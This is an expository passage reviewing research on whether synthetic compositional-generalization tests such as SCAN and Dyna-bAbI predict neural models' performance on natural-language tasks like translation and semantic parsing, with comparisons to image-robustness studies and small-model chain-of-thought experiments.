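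In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) rewrote the program that generates the bAbI tasks so that it could combine skills the original tasks test separately. For example, a new question might require both tracking an object that someone carries and working out whom "he" refers to. The researchers trained models on seven of the original tasks and tested them on stories that mixed those seven.

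Every reported model got at least 96% on the original tasks. On the mixtures, two networks designed for bAbI fell to 22% and 27%, while the pretrained T5 got 63%. The ranking of the designs on the mixtures was also closer to their ranking on SQuAD, with a tau of 0.78, compared with between −0.35 and 0.03 on the seven original tasks.

A test can achieve some of this agreement just by separating pretrained designs from the rest. Half of the 20 designs compared were pretrained, and all of those did better on SQuAD than the other half. A test that separated the two groups but ordered the designs within each at random would correctly order all 100 pairs across the groups and, on average, half of the other 90. Its tau would average 100/190, or 0.53. A version of Dyna-bAbI with only two tasks reached 0.51, so it may have detected little more than pretraining. The seven-task version had a clearly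 higher tau.

The same calculation makes the agreement between GeoQuery and Spider less impressive. In the study with six models, a test that only separated the two pretrained models from the other four would also reach 0.53, almost exactly the average for human-written datasets. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the agreement, but it cannot account for all of it, because BART did badly on some Spider splits.

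### Whether improvements carry over

A synthetic test could rank existing designs badly and still help researchers invent better ones. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, 2021) investigated this by changing a Transformer until it did better on SCAN and then using it for translation.

They started from the observation that convolutional networks, which combine each word only with its neighbours, do well on SCAN. They gave the Transformer a gate, a learned number that controls how much of the attention output each layer passes on. They then combined the gate with three ways of giving nearby words more influence: replacing attention with convolutions, cutting attention off beyond a fixed distance, or learning how much weight to give each distance.

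The table shows the results. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The last column summarizes results for translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, for which little training data was available.

| Change to the Transformer | "Jump" on SCAN | German to English (BLEU) | With little training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 34.64 | – |
| Gate | 17.2% | 34.28 | About the same, worse from Nepali |
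| Gate and convolutions | 25.7% | 33.44 | Mixed |
| Gate and fixed cutoff | 33.6% | 34.32 | Worse in every direction |
| Gate and learned distance weights | 43.0% | 34.66 | Better in every direction |

With plenty of German and English training data, the improvements on SCAN did not carry over to translation. The network that did best on SCAN was 0.02 points better at translation, well within the margin of error, and the other three were worse.

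With little training data, the network with learned distance weights improved its BLEU scores by 3.6% to 13.1%. These are relative gains on very low scores. The largest was from English to Nepali, where BLEU rose from 4.43 to 5.01. This fits the idea that an inductive bias matters most when there is too little data to learn the pattern directly. But the network with a fixed cutoff also did ten times as well on SCAN as the original and did worse on the same translations, so a higher SCAN score did not guarantee better translation. The learned distance weights may have helped translation for reasons unrelated to recombination.

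Chaabouni and colleagues also used the proceedings of the European Parliament to build a French version of the "jump" test. Some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it, so "new response" is "nouvelle réponse" but "specific response" is "réponse spécifique". They chose eight nouns and filtered the training data so that each appeared with only one adjective. For example, "response" appeared only with "specific". The test contained 659 sentences that paired these nouns with adjectives that take the opposite order, such as "new response".

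The network with learned distance weights included both the right noun and the right adjective in 14% more sentences, in relative terms, than the ordinary Transformer. It succeeded on 43.3% of the sentences that the best ordinary Transformer got wrong, while that Transformer succeeded on 21.5% of the sentences that the network with learned weights got wrong. When the ordinary Transformer failed, it typically left out the adjective or replaced it with one that fitted the familiar word order. For instance, it translated "good solution" as "solution adéquate" because "solution" had occurred only with an adjective after it.

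Some of these substitutions are acceptable translations, so the measure exaggerates the failure. Even so, the result is the best evidence in the study that SCAN can guide improvements. The gain appeared on natural sentences, with more than a million training examples, in a test that required the same kind of generalization as SCAN's "jump" test. Overall BLEU on these sentences rose only from 40.86 to 41.43, so an average score would have largely hidden the gain.

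### Methods that need tidy language

Systems designed for SCAN often depend on its regularity. In SCAN, "twice" is the only way to ask for two repetitions, while people can word the same question about a river in dozens of ways. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, found that performance on SCAN did not correlate well with performance on human-written questions. They also noted that most researchers who built specialised systems had tested them only on synthetic data.

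To test both abilities at once, Shaw and colleagues had to create compositional splits of human-written questions. The method of Keysers and colleagues requires the rules used to generate the questions, and human-written questions have no such rules. Shaw and colleagues therefore looked only at the queries, which have a known structure. In a query about the longest river, for example, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. Their splits make the compounds in training and test as different as possible, while ensuring that every atom appears at least once in training.

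They also built a system that learns a grammar. It begins with one rule for each training example, which amounts to a lookup table. It then looks for more general rules that can replace several specific ones and shorten the whole description. On SCAN, it learned that "x thrice" means x three times. On GeoQuery, it learned that "towns" can mean "cities" and that "names of" adds nothing to a query.

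This grammar solved SCAN. On human-written questions, it was usually right when it produced an answer, but it could not parse some of them, so the system used T5's answer for those. The combination ranked first on all eight SCAN and GeoQuery tests, while T5 alone had an average rank of 2.9 among the five systems compared. The researchers still considered the problem far from solved.

The result supports a limited form of the claim about improvement. A strict rule learner helped with realistic questions, but only when combined with a network that could handle varied wording. The grammar alone was enough for SCAN, so the researchers would have had no reason to include T5 if they had looked only at that test.

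### When composition should depend on context

Natural language also does not always follow the rules that models must follow to score well on synthetic tests. SCAN works like arithmetic, where 3 + 5 is 8 whatever surrounds it. In natural language, the meaning of a word can depend on distant parts of the sentence, as in "She hated bananas and she liked dates". To translate "dates" into Dutch, a translator has to know that it means the fruit, which only the first half of the sentence makes clear.

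Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, distinguish local composition, which works like arithmetic, from global composition, which uses wider context. They trained Transformers to translate English into Dutch, using one million, about nine million or 69 million sentence pairs. Because a sentence can have several good translations, they tested for consistency by changing one part of a sentence and checking whether the translation of the rest stayed the same.

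In one test, the researchers joined two unrelated sentences with "and", changed a noun in the first, and checked whether the translation of the second changed. It often did. Translations also changed when the researchers replaced a word with a synonym, such as "aubergine" with "eggplant". These models, trained entirely on natural text, therefore lacked some of the consistency that synthetic tests measure, so a concern raised by synthetic tests also applied to realistic use.

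According to Dankers and colleagues, some of the inconsistencies were mistakes, while others reflected the normal variety of translation. In other cases, the models were too local, translating idioms word by word instead of as a unit. A network that always composed meanings as SCAN requires would be consistent, but it would mistranslate "kicked the bucket" whenever the phrase meant "died".

More training data made the models more consistent. Dankers and colleagues find this awkward, because compositional ability is supposed to let a learner learn from few examples. The result also suggests why a network can fail on SCAN and still translate well. With millions of examples, it can acquire much of the consistency that it would not infer from a small training set.

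They conclude that researchers should study composition in natural language with tests made from real data. Such tests would avoid rewarding the wrong kind of locality but would give researchers less control. When a translation changes, the tester has to decide whether the change is a mistake, while each SCAN command has only one correct answer.

### A comparison with image recognition

Researchers in image recognition have compared synthetic and natural changes on a much larger scale. They can easily test a network on photographs with added noise, blur or artificial snow, but it is harder to collect new photographs that differ from the training set in realistic ways, such as by coming from another source.

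Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic changes often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. Most methods intended to make networks more robust did not help with natural changes. Training on larger and more varied collections of images sometimes helped, but a considerable gap remained.

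In-distribution accuracy was often a better guide. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that it correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data across many network designs, training methods and datasets. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for images of tissue from different hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) later found real datasets on which the two were inversely correlated, so choosing the network with the highest in-distribution accuracy could mean choosing one that did worse on shifted data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models those studies selected.

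In the image studies, ordinary accuracy often predicts accuracy on new photographs better than resistance to artificial noise does. This closely resembles the language results, where performance on a random split of GeoQuery agreed with performance on hard splits of Spider better than performance on SCAN did. However, adding blur or snow to an image does not test new combinations of familiar parts, so the image studies support general caution about synthetic changes but provide no direct evidence about compositional tests.

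A high correlation also doesn't mean that a network handles new data well, which is one reason why a test that ranks networks accurately can be a poor diagnostic test. If every network loses 15 points on new photographs, the ranking stays the same and the correlation is perfect, even though every network scores worse.

### From small trained models to large ones

Inferring a limit of large language models from the behaviour of small ones takes a further step, because the model changes as well as the data. A dispute over written-out reasoning shows the difficulty. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to write the result after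 each operation, as a simple form of step-by-step reasoning.

Two operations in a row give four possible sequences. When the test sequence had appeared in training, the models got 100% of complete answers right. When training included three of the sequences and the test used the fourth, they got 0.01% right. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to reach the familiar length. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning largely reproduces patterns in the training data and breaks down even under moderate changes.

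On the fourth sequence, the models wrote the first intermediate result correctly every time but almost never the second. If the fourth sequence is to move the first letter twice, for example, then "change the letters" always followed "move the first letter" in the three training sequences. A model could therefore ignore the second instruction after "move the first letter" without making any training errors.

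This is a failure of composition, but it comes from training with very little variety. The four sequences form a two-by-two grid with one cell held out. SCAN's grid was larger, and networks still needed many more verbs before they could generalize reliably to "jump". Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks could recombine 16 modules after training on enough of the combinations. The failure with two operations is consistent with both results, so it does not show that a model trained on varied tasks would also fail.

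To check whether their models were simply too small, the researchers trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and saw similar behaviour throughout. They found the same trends when they fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 14 billion. Size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the larger models learned the task from the same narrow data. Fine-tuning on narrow data can teach a capable model a shortcut, as it did with BERT on sentence pairs. The researchers did not test what such a model would do if someone explained the two operations and asked it to apply them.

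The models also only had to work out the two results. Reasoning models learn from a wide range of problems, and may try several approaches and check their work before answering. A failure to apply the right second operation is evidence about one part of that process, but it doesn't show whether checking would have caught the mistake.

The paper's mathematical argument is a version of the risk bound based on total variation distance. This bound can guarantee good performance when the training and test distributions are close, but it does not imply that a model will do badly when they are far apart.

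The best argument for small models is that a tester can control their training data. With the data controlled, the experiments show that writing out the steps does not guarantee generalization. The researchers acknowledge that letters and fixed operations leave out much of the richness of natural language.

They also found that the models learned the missing sequence quickly when examples of it were added at a rate of only about 15 in 100,000. A sceptic can say that the models still needed to see the pattern before they could use it. A developer can answer that a limit which disappears after so few examples is unlikely to survive in a model trained on much of the web, at least for common patterns.

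### What a diagnostic test needs to show

The case against synthetic tests is that they can direct research towards the wrong goal. Models ranked differently on SCAN than on human-written questions, and most changes that raised SCAN scores did not improve German translation. SCAN also rewards a kind of strict locality that would make translation worse.

Synthetic tests can be useful even if they don't predict how networks rank on realistic tasks. Chaabouni and colleagues argue that diagnostic tests become more valuable as average performance improves, because they help researchers find the remaining gaps. A network that mistranslates an adjective only when the adjective appears with an unfamiliar noun can have an excellent average score. Unless researchers test such combinations separately, they won't find the error, and people who need those sentences translated will still get incorrect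 translations.

For this purpose, a low correlation with an ordinary benchmark is not a serious objection, but the tester does need to show, rather than assume, that the weakness exists outside the synthetic test. For example, BART scored 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" test, yet it came second among the six models on the hard splits of both GeoQuery and Spider. Someone who took the SCAN score as a measure of BART's general ability to recombine would have expected it to do much worse on those splits.

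The French adjective test is a good example of how to connect a synthetic test to realistic performance. Researchers started with a specific failure on SCAN, involving a word that occurs in only one construction, and looked for the same situation in natural text. They held out the relevant combinations, checked whether an ordinary Transformer made similar mistakes, and tested whether a change that helped on SCAN reduced those mistakes. This takes much more work than generating commands from a grammar, and each such test covers only one kind of failure.
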